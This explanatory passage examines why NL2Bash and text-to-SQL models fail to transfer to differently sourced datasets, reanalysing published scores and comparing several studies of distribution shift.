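The model was essentially the one that had won the competition. In *A Transformer-based Approach for Translating Natural Language to Bash Commands*, Fu, Teng and colleagues had compared it with several designs built on recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer got a competition score of 0.522, and the best recurrent design got 0.495.

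The model has an encoder, which turns the request into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those into a command, one piece at a time. Each has six layers. Before the request reaches the encoder, a program removes words such as "a" and "the", reduces the remaining words to their base forms and replaces file names and other values with placeholders. Fu and colleagues trained several copies of the model for 2,500 steps and combined the best four. The system returns five commands for each request. It finds them by beam search, which keeps the most probable unfinished commands at every step and extends each of them.

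They put 80% of the generated pairs into a training set and the other 20% into a test set, which comes to 57,364 and 14,341 pairs. They trained the model on NL2Bash, on the generated dataset and on both together, with these results:

| Training data | Tested on NL2Bash | Tested on the generated dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NL2Bash | 52.3% | −6.67% |
| Generated dataset | −13% | 31.6% |
| Both | 48% | 31.7% |

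(Anyone who looks up the original table should know that it lists the generated dataset as "NLC2CMD", a name that the same paper also uses for the competition's 10,347 pairs.)

The percentages are competition scores. A system that returned one command per request, always with zero confidence, would score 0%. Both models scored below 0% on the other dataset.

The model trained on NL2Bash drops by 59 points when tested on the generated dataset, from 52.3 to −6.67, and the one trained on the generated dataset drops by about 45 when tested on NL2Bash. As with the image datasets, part of such a drop comes from the difficulty of the new test, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that the NL2Bash model is worse at handling new data. Even a model trained on 57,364 pairs from the same source gets only 31.6% on the generated test set.

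Comparing scores within a column avoids the problem, because the test stays the same and only the training data change. On NL2Bash, the model trained on generated pairs scores 65 points below the one trained on NL2Bash. On the generated dataset, the model trained on NL2Bash scores 38 points below the one trained on generated pairs. By this comparison, the model trained on generated pairs transfers worse, although it had more than five times as many training pairs. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because a gap cannot be as large on a test where even the model trained on matching data scores low.

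Fu and colleagues do not specify which NL2Bash examples they used for the tests in the first column. They may have used the competition's final test set of 1,867 pairs, as they did for their error analysis. In that case, 46% of the requests in the column came from the Tellina log and the public data drive instead of NL2Bash, and the model trained on NL2Bash may have seen many of the others during training. The 65-point loss would still come from comparing two models on the same requests, but the 52.3% would not be a score only on unseen requests from the same source as the training data.

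Each cell has only one score, with no margin of error and no repeated training runs. Hoeffding's inequality, adapted to a scale from −1 to 1, gives an idea of how much the choice of test requests could affect a score. At least 95% of the time, a score should be within about 6 points of its expected value with 1,867 requests, and within about 2 points with 14,341. Training the same network again from a different random start would add variation of unknown size. The losses of 65 and 38 points are much too large for either source of variation to explain, but differences of a few points are not.

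Fu and colleagues conclude that testing whether a model generalises requires a hold-out dataset that was sourced differently, and the table supports this conclusion. The two same-source scores alone gave no reason to expect negative scores elsewhere. The usual signs of a good dataset would not have helped predict them either, because the generated dataset was larger than NL2Bash and all of its commands ran.

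The failure on NL2Bash is more worrying than the failure on the generated dataset, because people wrote or copied the NL2Bash descriptions. When the model trained on NL2Bash fails on the generated dataset, the English description may not match the command. Fu and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar combinations of flags led to inaccurate back-translations.

They also conclude that the existing datasets are too small and too uniform to produce models that generalise. This may be true, but the table is weaker evidence for it. To show that size or diversity was the cause, they would have had to vary one while keeping the source the same.

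### How many answers were right?

A score of −13% sounds as if the model got almost nothing right, but it doesn't fix the share of right answers. As a rough model, suppose that a share p of the requests succeed, meaning that at least one of the five commands gets a positive score, and that these requests average 0.8. The remaining requests fail, with an average of f. Then

0.8p + f(1 − p) = −0.13

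and so p = (−0.13 − f) / (0.8 − f).

The answer depends heavily on f. Fu and colleagues' system states full confidence only in its first command and at most 0.5 in each of the other four. If all five are entirely wrong, they average between −0.6 and −0.2, depending on the confidence stated for the last four. With full confidence in all five, the average would be −1.

The following figures are purely illustrative. They show the share of successes that would produce each published score under three assumptions about the failures:

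| Training data and test data | Score | Failures average −1 | Failures average −0.6 | Failures average −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Bash, tested on NL2Bash | 52.3% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Generated, tested on NL2Bash | −13% | 48% | 34% | 7% |
| Generated, tested on generated | 31.6% | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| NL2Bash, tested on generated | −6.67% | 52% | 38% | 13% |

The model trained on generated data could thus have found a usable command for almost half of the NL2Bash requests or for one in fourteen. The true share could be even lower, because a command with only the first half of a pipe right can score zero, and enough of these near misses would produce an average of −13% without a single success. A command counted as a success may also be incorrect, because a command with a missing flag can still have a positive score.

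The confidence rule makes the right-hand columns more realistic than the −1 column, and an error analysis of the same model also suggests this. Of the competition's 1,867 test requests, Fu and colleagues count 52.2% as translated correctly, 33.9% as having the wrong utility, and 14.0% as having wrong flags. The model's average score was also about 0.52. If each correct translation scored 1, the correct translations alone account for this average, so the points lost on wrong utilities must have roughly equalled the points gained on commands with wrong flags. Those commands could have added at most 0.14 to the average, so the requests with wrong utilities could not have averaged much below −0.4.

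If failures after transfer scored similarly, at −0.4 or above, then −13% would mean the model succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the requests. This estimate is uncertain for two reasons. The share of correct translations and the average score are nearly equal, so Fu and colleagues may have taken the share from the score, in which case it adds no information. The model may also have been more or less confident about requests from the other dataset. Running the commands on hand-checked requests, as Westenfelder and colleagues later did with other models, would measure the share of correct translations directly.

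The same uncertainty affects the size of the losses. A 65-point drop in score means a 65-point drop in the share of successes only if failures average −0.2. If they average −0.6, the share falls by 47 points, and if they average −1, by 36. The loss is large under all three assumptions, but the table does not establish that 65 requests in every hundred went from right to wrong.

### Training on both datasets

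The model trained on both datasets scored 48% on NL2Bash and 31.7% on the generated dataset, close to the best score on each. Fu and colleagues take this as further evidence that large and diverse training data make a model more robust.

Both test sets in this row now come from sources that were also in the training data, so neither is a hold-out dataset in the paper's sense of the term.

Suppose the two separately trained models were combined with a switch that predicted which dataset each request came from and sent it to the matching model. If the switch were always right, this system would score 52.3% on NL2Bash and 31.6% on the generated dataset, slightly better overall than the model trained on both. But it would send requests from a third source to a model trained on nothing like them. The model trained on both datasets may have learned something more general, but these scores don't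 show that it has.

Neither dataset clearly improved the model's score on the other. An improvement might have been expected if the model had learned something about Bash that applies to both. Adding the generated pairs to NL2Bash lowered the score on NL2Bash by 4.3 points, and adding NL2Bash to the generated pairs raised the score on the generated dataset by 0.1 points. Both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. The 0.1-point gain is also unsurprising because NL2Bash would have added only about 10,000 pairs to the 57,364 generated ones.

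The row does show that a single network of this size can learn both datasets with little loss of performance on either. This is useful to someone who knows in advance which kinds of request a system will receive and can collect training examples of each, but it doesn't show how the system will handle other kinds.

Testing for that would have required a third source that was kept out of training, such as the Tellina log. If the first column does use the competition's test set, that column already includes some of the log's requests, but Fu and colleagues don't report a separate score for them.

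### Replacing the generated pairs with ChatGPT's

Fu and colleagues later tried a much simpler way of generating data. They asked ChatGPT for a Bash command 44,671 times at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how much the answers vary). Only 6% of the commands were duplicates. They ran the rest through the parser from their earlier work, which accepted 41.7% of them. ChatGPT then translated the accepted commands into English at a temperature of 0, producing 17,050 pairs. This pipeline took three days to build, compared with two months for the first.

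A model trained on these pairs scored about 10% on NL2Bash, compared with −13% for the model trained on the first generated dataset. It scored 23 points higher with less than a third as many training pairs, so having too few pairs can't explain the first model's low score. It was still about 42 points below the model trained on NL2Bash, which scored 52.3%. Under the same illustrative assumptions as before, a score of 10% would mean success on 61%, 50% or 30% of requests, depending on whether failures average −1, −0.6 or −0.2.

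Fu and colleagues also added the ChatGPT pairs to NL2Bash and found no drop in performance, and they conclude that the new data are of higher quality than the old. That may well be right, but ChatGPT both chose the commands, which changed the utilities and flags, and wrote the English. Pairing the old commands with new ChatGPT descriptions would have shown how much of the gain came from the English alone.

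It is also unclear whether the ChatGPT pairs count as a different source. NL2Bash had been public since 2018, and its commands came from forums and tutorials that were already public. ChatGPT was trained on a large amount of web text, which may have included the corpus, the pages its commands came from, or both. Some of the 23-point improvement could therefore come from training pairs that resemble NL2Bash because ChatGPT was trained on the same material. If so, the improvement would be a poor guide to performance on requests from other sources.

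Fu and colleagues call this work preliminary. They do not report how either the ChatGPT-trained model or the NL2Bash model did on withheld ChatGPT pairs. The experiment appears in their preprint, posted in February 2023 and last revised that June, but not in the journal version, which has the same transfer table.

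## Why did the models fail to transfer, and how much of the failure lies in the data?

The model trained on NL2Bash scored −6.67% on the generated dataset, and the model trained on generated pairs scored −13% on NL2Bash. Many differences between the datasets could have hurt only one model. If a utility appears in only one dataset, for instance, the model trained on the other can't produce it, but the model trained with it loses nothing, because its test doesn't require that utility.

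| Difference | NL2Bash | Generated dataset | Which model it could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct utilities | 117 | About 35 | The one trained on generated pairs |
| Commands that begin with `find` | 63.44% | 69.9% | Neither, by much |
| Commands with a pipe | 31.36% | 46.22% | Both |
| Pipes in one command | Sometimes several | At most one | The one trained on generated pairs |
| Flags on one utility | Sometimes more than three | At most three (with rare exceptions) | The one trained on generated pairs |
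| Mix of flags | Popular flags dominate | All flags have equal weight | Both |
| Author of the English | People | A model trained on NL2Bash | Both |

### A program that always answers `find`

`find` opens a similar share of commands in both datasets, so a model that falls back on `find` when unsure has a habit that works about equally well on either. To see how far the habit alone would get, imagine a program that ignores the request and always returns the bare word `find` with full confidence. If the reference begins with `find` and has flags, the program has the right utility and none of the flags, which scores 0. If the reference begins with anything else, the program scores −1. Assuming that every `find` reference has flags, its average on NL2Bash is

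0.6344 × 0 + 0.3656 × (−1) ≈ −0.37

and its average on the generated dataset is about −0.30.

Pipes lower both figures, because the program supplies only one utility and a piped reference has two or more. A reference that begins with `find` and has one pipe scores −0.5 instead of 0. In the generated dataset, all the piped commands begin with `find`, and the average falls to about −0.53. On NL2Bash, it falls to between −0.41 and −0.54, depending on how many of the piped commands begin with `find`.

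On average, the transferred models did little or no better than the `find` program, which never reads the request. Their scores of −0.13 and −0.067 look much better partly because the system that Fu and colleagues built assigns less confidence to its last four commands, which reduces the penalty for failure. If the `find` program returned its one word five times with the same confidences, it would average between −0.07 and −0.22 on NL2Bash before counting pipes, and between −0.06 and −0.18 on the generated dataset. Both transferred models' scores fall inside these ranges. With pipes counted, the range for the generated dataset becomes −0.11 to −0.32, so the model trained on NL2Bash did slightly better there than the program.

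A similar calculation limits how much of the failure the choice of first utility can explain. Suppose a model began every command with `find` and got the rest right whenever `find` was correct. It would score about +0.27 on NL2Bash and +0.40 on the generated dataset. The real models scored about 0.40 and 0.46 lower, respectively, so they must also have made errors after the first word or used another utility where `find` was correct.

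### Utilities, flags and pipes that a model had never seen

The generator drew its utilities from NL2Bash, so the training data for the NL2Bash model included every utility in the generated dataset, and missing utilities can't explain that model's failure. They can explain part of the failure in the other direction. On NL2Bash, the model trained on generated pairs scored 65 points lower than the model trained on NL2Bash, an average loss of 0.65 per request on the scale from −1 to 1. A single request can lose at most 2, so missing utilities could account for the whole loss only if at least about a third of the requests needed a utility that the generated data lacked.

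That share is probably too high. In Lin and colleagues' release, the 52 rarest utilities appear 984 times, so they affect at most 11% of the 9,305 commands. The generated dataset also lacks about fifteen utilities that are more common, and these would have to account for the remaining fifth or so of the corpus for the share to be right. If Fu and colleagues used the competition's test set, the requests from outside NL2Bash could have raised the share further.

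Unfamiliar flags mainly affect the other model. Lin and colleagues counted how many of each utility's flags appear in their training set:

| Utility | Flags in the manual | Flags in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 103 | 68 |
| `grep` | 82 | 42 |
| `sort` | 50 | 19 |
| `xargs` | 32 | 15 |

The generator gave every flag equal weight. If it picked three different `find` flags at random from the manual's list, there would be a 72% chance that at least one was missing from the NL2Bash training set. For `grep` the chance would be 87%. These figures are rough because some of the missing flags are long spellings of short ones that do appear, such as `--target-directory` for the `-t` flag of `cp`, and because the test that removed failing commands may have removed more of the obscure flags.

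Even so, unfamiliar flags alone wouldn't produce a negative average. A model that finds two of the reference's three flags still scores 0.67, and one that gets the utility right but leaves out every flag scores 0. A model falls below zero only if it chooses wrong utilities, misses utilities after a pipe, or adds flags that don't belong.

The model trained on generated pairs had the opposite problem with flags. The commands people favour recur often in NL2Bash, but nothing in the generated training data made the model more likely to produce them.

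Pipes also affect the two models differently. The generator's only piped pattern makes up about 9.6% of NL2Bash, so the model trained on NL2Bash had roughly 1,000 examples of it, though the pattern is far more common in the generated test set. Another 21.7% of NL2Bash commands have pipes that the generator never produced, because they join other utilities or use more than one pipe. If the model trained on generated pairs got the first utility right on these and missed the rest, it would lose roughly one point on each, or about 22 points overall. That is a third of its loss, though some of these commands also contain missing utilities, so the two effects overlap.

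The generated commands are also shorter. Apart from a few nested commands, they have at most two utilities and six flags. A model trained on short commands may well fail on long ones, but the model trained on NL2Bash also failed, even though it faced the easier change from longer commands to shorter ones.

### Overfitting and the style of the English

Fu and colleagues suspect that the model trained on NL2Bash overfitted, learning peculiarities of its small training set instead of patterns that hold more widely. Its score of 52.3% on test data from the same source seems to count against this, but memorised pairs could have raised that score if the test set overlapped with the training data.

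Corpus size can't fully explain the failure, though, because the model trained on more than five times as many pairs also failed.

Differences in writing style are harder to assess because no published score isolates their effect. The back-translation model learned its phrasing from NL2Bash, which should have made transfer easier, but machine-written English may still be less varied. In NL2Bash, a command has 1.23 different descriptions on average and as many as 22, while Fu and colleagues' generated dataset has one description per command, all from the same model. A model trained on such uniform English could fail when people phrase the same request differently.

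### Does the English match the commands?

Wrong descriptions could have hurt both models. The back-translation model learned what flags mean only from the pairs in NL2Bash. When a command contained a `sort` flag that never occurs in NL2Bash, the model could only omit the flag from the description or guess its meaning, and the resulting English described a different command.

Suppose the back-translation model always described one such flag as "in reverse order". A model trained on the generated pairs could learn to produce that flag for this phrase, and it would score well on the generated test set. The model trained on NL2Bash would answer with `-r`, which does reverse the order, and lose points for a correct translation. On NL2Bash, the model trained on generated pairs would return the wrong flag when a person actually wanted reverse order.

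In this invented case, one defect in the data causes failures in both directions. Even a competent translator would lose points on the generated test set, though the loss would look like a failure to generalise.

If a description omits a flag, even the model trained on generated pairs can produce that flag only by luck. Such omissions would lower the same-source score, and 31.6% is low for a model trained on 57,364 pairs to produce fairly short commands. Fu and colleagues also suspect that inaccurate descriptions caused the low score.

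But the models might have scored low even with correct descriptions. When every flag is equally likely, a model can't fill gaps in its understanding by guessing the most common one, as it can on NL2Bash. Determining how much of the shortfall comes from errors in the generated descriptions would require checking them by hand.

Human-written pairs also contain errors. Lin and colleagues found errors in 15 of 100 training pairs, most of them small. Westenfelder and colleagues checked the 224 pairs that the InterCode benchmark had taken from NL2Bash and rejected 113 of them. Eleven were duplicates. Of the rest, 57 had a request that was impossible or too vague to carry out, and 67 had a command that didn't do the task or didn't run (some pairs had both faults). Their figures are higher partly because they applied a stricter standard, requiring each pair to work in a particular file system.

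Fu and colleagues compared quality differently, and the human-written corpus looked worse. All the finished generated commands passed their test run, but only 22.8% of the original ones (2,360 of 10,348) did. This comparison doesn't measure the quality of the English descriptions, since a command can run perfectly even if its description doesn't match it.

A command's failure to run is also weak evidence that the original command is wrong. The virtual machine may have lacked a file or folder, or the test may have filled a placeholder with an unsuitable value. NL2Bash's placeholders are coarse. Its parser uses the label "regular expression" (a search pattern) for any argument it can't classify, so the original argument may have been a separator or a format string. The generator used 15 more specific types, which Fu and colleagues chose partly so that the commands would run.

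The check of InterCode gives an idea of how often the test environment is at fault. In 18 of the 224 pairs (8.0%), Westenfelder and colleagues found nothing wrong with the request or the command, but the test system lacked a file, setting or utility that the command needed. InterCode's makers had built those file systems specially for the commands, so a general-purpose virtual machine would presumably cause many more such failures.

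### Which part of the command goes wrong?

If we knew which errors the transferred models made, we could rule out some of these explanations, but Fu and colleagues published an error analysis only for the original dataset. On 1,867 test requests, more than two-thirds of the errors were wrong utilities. The model most often confused `ls` and `grep` with `find`. Fu and colleagues conclude that having enough examples of each utility matters more than a wide variety of flags. They also think this explains the low score on the generated dataset, where utilities that are rare in NL2Bash are more common.

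They describe the 1,867 requests as a separate, independently created test set. The competition's final test set, over half of which came from NL2Bash, also had exactly 1,867 requests. If the two sets are the same, the analysis mostly describes mistakes on familiar kinds of request, and mistakes on a new source could be quite different.

The counting method also makes utilities look worse than flags. A prediction that gets both wrong presumably counts only as a utility error, since the flags hardly matter once the utility is wrong. Some of the errors may also be correct commands that use a different utility from the reference.

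Two other results suggest that utilities are a weak point. Lin and colleagues examined their two best systems' mistakes on 100 requests and found that the most common cause was a utility or flag with few training examples. Westenfelder and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger general-purpose model from Meta, gave to each piece of the correct commands. The first piece, the utility, was on average ten thousand times less probable than the pieces that followed.

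That second result may overstate the difficulty. Chat models often begin with an explanation or formatting marks, which alone makes a bare utility name unlikely to come first. Forcing the model to begin with a utility raised its accuracy from 46% to 51%, but extracting the command from its formatted answer raised it to 53%.

### A test with no wrong labels

Programs whose behaviour a computer can check make it possible to measure how much a shift can reduce performance when all the data are correct. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) does this with arithmetic formulas of one variable, such as exp(cos(x × x)). The model receives 1,000 input values with their outputs and has to write a formula that reproduces them. The data contain no English descriptions that could be wrong, and the outputs are correct because the original formula produced them.

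They listed every formula with up to six operations, discarded those that seldom give a valid number, and kept about seven million. Each formula then received two sets of coordinates:

- **Structure.** They cut the formula's syntax tree into small overlapping pieces, counted the pieces, and compressed the counts into 32 numbers.
- **Behaviour.** They calculated the formula's outputs at fixed points, rescaled them so that the shape of the curve mattered and its height did not, and compressed the result into 32 numbers.

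The straight-line distance between two formulas' coordinates measures how much the formulas differ in structure or behaviour. The researchers could therefore calculate how far any test formula was from the nearest training formula, which is impossible for a model trained on an undisclosed collection of web text.

Their first experiment changed only how often different formulas occurred. They drew three training sets of a million formulas each from the same seven million. One was spread evenly over structures, one evenly over behaviours, and a "diverse" one gave each distinct function equal weight while keeping different ways of writing it. They trained a Transformer from scratch on each and tested it on 1,000 new formulas of each kind. The figures are the percentages solved with a single attempt:

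| Training set | Tested on diverse | Tested on even behaviours | Tested on even structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even structures | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Even behaviours | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

The model trained on evenly spread behaviours had the best same-source score in the table and the worst scores on the other two tests. On the behaviour test, the model trained on evenly spread structures solved less than half as many formulas as the model with matching training data. A change in frequencies can therefore greatly lower a model's score even when every label is right and any kind of formula can appear in training. The two Bash datasets differ in a similar way, since one reflects how popular each flag is and the other does not.

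In their second experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained on formulas from the central 80% of the space and tested on new formulas from inside and outside that region. When the region was defined by behaviour, the model solved 13.1% both inside and outside. When it was defined by structure, the model solved 18.8% inside and 13.0% outside, a relative loss of about 30%. Ten attempts per formula raised these scores to 41.6% and 30.5%, but the relative loss was still 27%. Larger models did better both inside and outside but did not close the gap. So the model could produce unfamiliar curves from familiar structures, but had more trouble with unfamiliar structures.

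A formula's distance from the training data also mattered. When Voigt and colleagues tested models on sets that differed from that data, the formulas the models solved were, on average, closer to a training formula than the ones they failed.

These results suggest that correcting the English in the generated Bash dataset would not remove the whole transfer loss. New combinations of flags and new pipes are structural changes, which hurt performance even with perfect data. The networks had two to eight layers and no earlier training on web text, so they were fairly similar to the six-layer model that failed on Bash. But a 30% loss is much milder than a fall to the level of a program that always answers `find`. This hints that something besides structure went wrong with Bash, and wrong descriptions are an obvious candidate. The evidence is weak because the tasks and scoring are so different.

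The absolute scores also depend heavily on how the formulas were chosen. In a stricter rerun, Voigt and colleagues kept only the shortest formula for each distinct function, and the best single-attempt score fell from 30.5% to 2.4%. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative ways to write the same function, but they also cut the training set from 1,000,000 formulas to 100,000, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

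### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing experiment is to have people write new English descriptions of a sample of the generated commands. At the freelancers' pace of fifty pairs an hour, 1,000 descriptions would take about twenty hours. Both existing models could then translate the old and new descriptions of each command. If wrong descriptions caused much of the failure, the model trained on NL2Bash should do clearly better with the human English, and the model trained on generated pairs might do worse, because it has learned the back-translation model's mistakes. If the NL2Bash model's score hardly changed, the commands would be the more likely cause.

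The reverse experiment needs no new human-written descriptions. One could train the back-translation model without the NL2Bash test pairs, have it describe the test commands, and give those descriptions to the model trained on NL2Bash. The commands would stay the same, so any drop from 52.3% would be due to the machine-written English. However, the test commands contain mostly popular flags, so machine-written English probably lowers the score more on the generated dataset.

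Sorting the existing predictions into groups would take even less work. One group would contain only requests whose reference command has no pipe and uses only utilities and flags found in both training sets. If the transferred models still scored near or below zero on this group, missing utilities, unseen flags and unfamiliar pipes could not be the main explanation. Each of the other groups would add one difficulty, such as an unseen flag, to show how much it lowers the score. The `find` program's score on each group would serve as a baseline.

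Testing the effects of flag frequency and dataset size would require new training runs. Fu and colleagues' generator can produce billions of commands, so one could sample its flags in the proportions found in NL2Bash and see whether transfer improves. To test size, one could train on a random 10,347 of the generated pairs, as many as in the competition's version of NL2Bash. If that model also scored about −13% on NL2Bash, adding more pairs from the same generator would be unlikely to help.

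## Does the same failure appear in other kinds of code generation?

The Bash comparison used two datasets and one kind of network. Researchers have run similar comparisons for database queries, regular expressions and JavaScript functions. In a few of these, the two tests differed mainly in one factor, which helps to separate causes that are combined in the Bash scores.

### New queries to a familiar database

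SQL is the standard language for getting information out of a database. A text-to-SQL model receives a question and the database's schema (the list of its tables and columns) and writes a query. GeoQuery, a collection of questions about US geography, pairs "How many people live in mississippi?" with

`select population from state where state_name = 'mississippi'`

Most early text-to-SQL studies took question-query pairs from one database and split them at random into training and test sets. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* that the same query can then appear in both sets, with a different name in it and a differently worded question. Their own dataset, Advising, has 4,570 questions about university courses but only 211 distinct queries once placeholders replace the names and numbers.

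One system was built to test how many questions could be answered by recognising known queries. It picks a training query as a template and fills in names from the question, so it can't write a new query. On the usual split, it got 80% of the questions right on Advising, 57% on GeoQuery and 46% on ATIS, a set of questions about flights. A neural network that could in principle write any query, and could copy words from the question, got 70%, 71% and 51% respectively.

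Finegan-Dollak and colleagues then put all the questions that share a query into the same part of the split. On this "query split", the template system necessarily scored 0% on every dataset. The network fell to 0% on Advising, 20% on GeoQuery and 32% on ATIS. It also fell from 59% to 5% on Scholar (questions about academic papers) and from 100% to 4% on Restaurants. On Advising, 675 of the network's 705 answers were copies of another query in the dataset, apart from the names.

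The network had apparently learned to do much the same as the template system. This makes it less surprising that the NLC2CMD entry that only looked up old commands scored 0.429. Lin and colleagues made sure that no command appeared in both the training and test data, but two commands that differ only in a file name can still fall on opposite sides of their split. A query split would keep them together. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) uses a stricter version that also masks the names of tables and columns, so queries with the same structure can't be separated.

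The query split lowered scores only slightly in two cases. One was Academic, another set of questions about papers, where the network's score fell from 81% to 74%. Academic has 185 distinct queries for 196 questions, so the two ways of splitting it are nearly the same. But that can't be the whole reason for the good result, because IMDB (films) and Yelp (local businesses) also have little repetition, and the network scored low on both splits of each. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that Academic is more regular. All its questions begin with "return me", followed by the thing wanted and any conditions.

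In the other case, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues used versions of GeoQuery and ATIS with logical formulas in place of SQL, and the query split hardly lowered accuracy. The formulas follow the English more closely, so two questions with the same SQL often have different formulas. The researchers think this gave the network more practice in combining pieces. The loss on new structures therefore depends partly on the language a dataset's answers are written in.

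### From Spider to eight older datasets

Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, changed the source of the data between training and testing, which a query split keeps the same. They trained a network mainly on Spider, a collection of 10,181 questions about 200 databases, but also on WikiSQL, a large set of simpler questions about single Wikipedia tables. They then tested it on the eight datasets from the earlier study, which different researchers had built at different times and for different purposes.

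The network started from BERT, a language model already trained on general text. The network's input included each database's schema but not its contents. Suhr and colleagues ran the network's queries and counted those that returned the same result as the reference query. On Spider's own development set, 69.0% did.

They also had to deal with correct answers that were empty. On the full Restaurants dataset, a program that always returned an empty result would have scored 51.6%, and the network scored 45.2%. The trained model thus did worse than a program that ignored the question. Suhr and colleagues therefore removed questions with empty answers. They also removed questions that depend on an unstated local rule, such as the one in Restaurants that a "good" restaurant has a rating above 2.5. The third column of figures below gives the scores on the remaining questions:

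| Dataset | Questions that name the columns they need | Tables per query | Trained on Spider and WikiSQL | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 72.4% | 1.7 | 69.0% | (same) |
| GeoQuery | 32.4% | 1.4 | 41.6% | 71% |
| IMDB | 4.6% | 1.9 | 24.6% | 26% |
| Yelp | 7.0% | 2.2 | 19.8% | 12% |
| Academic | 8.2% | 3.2 | 8.2% | 81% |
| Restaurants | 0.0% | 2.6 | 3.7% | 100% |
| Advising | 0.5% | 3.2 | 2.3% | 70% |
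| ATIS | 0.2% | 6.4 | 0.8% | 51% |
| Scholar | 1.0% | 3.3 | 0.5% | 59% |

Except in the Spider row, the last column and the number of tables per query come from Finegan-Dollak and colleagues. They used an older, weaker copying network, tested it on unfiltered questions, and compared the text of the queries instead of the results, so the last two columns are only roughly comparable. On six of the eight datasets, the network trained on other data still did far worse than the older one trained on that dataset. It did about as well or better on IMDB and Yelp, which have only 131 and 128 questions, so a model trained on them had little to learn from.

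Spider's development questions also concern databases missing from its training set, so new databases alone can't explain the drop. The cause must be some other difference between Spider and the older datasets.

One possible cause is that Spider's questions often contain the names of the columns the query needs. Suhr and colleagues cite a question that asks for the emails of professionals in either of two states, where the database has columns called `email_address` and `state`. The network scored below 4% on the four datasets where at most 1% of questions contain the needed column names.

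The schemas are another possible explanation, and the table fits it about equally well. The more tables an average query uses, the lower the score tends to be. An average ATIS query uses 6.4 tables, and the database has 32. The database also stores a flight's departure and arrival airports in two columns that refer to the same column of another table. Suhr and colleagues had trained their network to write a shortened form of SQL that can't express such a link and covers only 17.3% of the ATIS reference queries. But the score was also 0.8% when the network wrote full SQL, so the shortened form wasn't the only obstacle.

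With eight datasets, and with unhelpful phrasing and complicated schemas so often found together, the scores can't tell us how much of the drop comes from each. Suhr and colleagues went further and examined twenty predictions from each dataset by hand. The most common errors were:

- **Wrong column for a name (40.0% of predictions).** Asked for "James Bond" directors, the network looked for a director called James Bond.
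- **Missing condition (31.3%).** Asked for the year of a particular paper, it returned the years of all papers.
- **Name divided wrongly (28.8%).** It looked for a course named "FIN 340", although the database stores the department and the number separately.
- **Wrong column by convention (26.9%).** Asked for "papers from 2014", it returned their titles, while the reference query returns their identification numbers.
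- **Misread phrase (20.0%).** Asked "how many people live in austin", it counted rows instead of reading the population column.

Some predictions had more than one of these errors, so the shares can't be added up. The misread phrases come from the wording. The wrong columns and wrongly divided names come from both the wording and the schema, since the network had to infer how an unfamiliar database stores something that the question mentions only indirectly. A missing condition could have either cause.

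Annotation conventions account for the 26.9%. These errors matter least to users, who would probably rather have the titles. A model cannot avoid them without examples from the dataset. This is the posterior drift that Tian describes. The share of such errors may be higher on the full datasets, because the filter had already removed some of them.

Later test sets isolate the effect of phrasing on accuracy. *Reward-SQL* (2025) uses Spider-Syn, which keeps Spider's databases but rewrites the questions, using synonyms for words that match table or column names.

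### What recent text-to-SQL models do

Suhr and colleagues' network had been trained on little SQL before Spider and WikiSQL. Current systems start from language models already trained on a great deal of code, so training on one dataset is more of an adjustment. *Do LLMs Align with My Task?* (Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned such models on one SQL dataset and tested them on another. Accuracy still fell in some cases, while in others it rose or stayed the same.

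They looked for a way to predict this from the structure of the queries. Their method removes table names, column names and values from each query, and counts the fragments that remain, up to 15 pieces long. It then compares the fragment frequencies of two collections using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and converts the result into an alignment score:

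A = e<sup>−D/c</sup>

where c is a scaling constant. Two identical distributions have an alignment of 1. Fine-tuning should help if the training queries are better aligned with the test queries than the model's own first attempts are.

Training and test queries from the same dataset had an alignment of 0.81 for Spider, 0.74 for BIRD (a harder collection with 95 real-world databases) and 0.88 for Gretel (a large machine-made collection). BIRD's training queries had an alignment of only 0.49 with Spider and 0.42 with Gretel. Before fine-tuning, the queries produced by CodeLlama 7B, a code model from Meta, had an alignment of 0.68 with Gretel. Fine-tuning on the BIRD queries, which were less aligned with Gretel than the model's own, lowered the model's alignment with Gretel by 0.22.

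The same fine-tuning hardly affected the newer Qwen2.5-Coder models from Alibaba. Their alignment with Gretel did not change, and their alignment with Spider changed by between −0.02 and +0.05. The measure doesn't predict every case, however. It implies that training on BIRD should also have moved both CodeLlama models away from Spider. The 13B model's alignment fell by 0.17, but the 7B model's rose by 0.23. Alignment also measures only the form of a query, and a query with a typical form can still be wrong. Rafiei and colleagues nevertheless found that alignment strongly predicted whether fine-tuning improved accuracy.

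*DualSQL* (2026) is a case where transfer held up. It trained Qwen3-4B, another Alibaba model, only on BIRD, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its own attempts turn out. The share of queries with the right result rose from 59.6% to 68.0% on BIRD and from 78.9% to 81.9% on Spider. Errors therefore fell by about 21% on BIRD and 14% on Spider, so most of the benefit carried over. The higher final score on Spider is not evidence of transfer, because Spider was already the easier test before training.

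This is good news about the training method, but Spider may not have been a new source for the model. It has been public since 2018, and Qwen3 could have seen its questions in web text before the BIRD training began. *COAL-SQL* (2026) also trains on BIRD and adds a test on EHRSQL, which differs more from BIRD than Spider does. EHRSQL's questions concern electronic health records, many depend on times and dates, and some have no answer in the database.

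Not every kind of model transfers so well. *Text2SQL-Flow* (2025) trained models to find examples similar to a question, a step that some systems use before writing a query. The model trained only on BIRD did well on BIRD but much worse on Spider. Adding Spider's training data to BIRD's did not reliably fix this, and it even made results on Spider worse.

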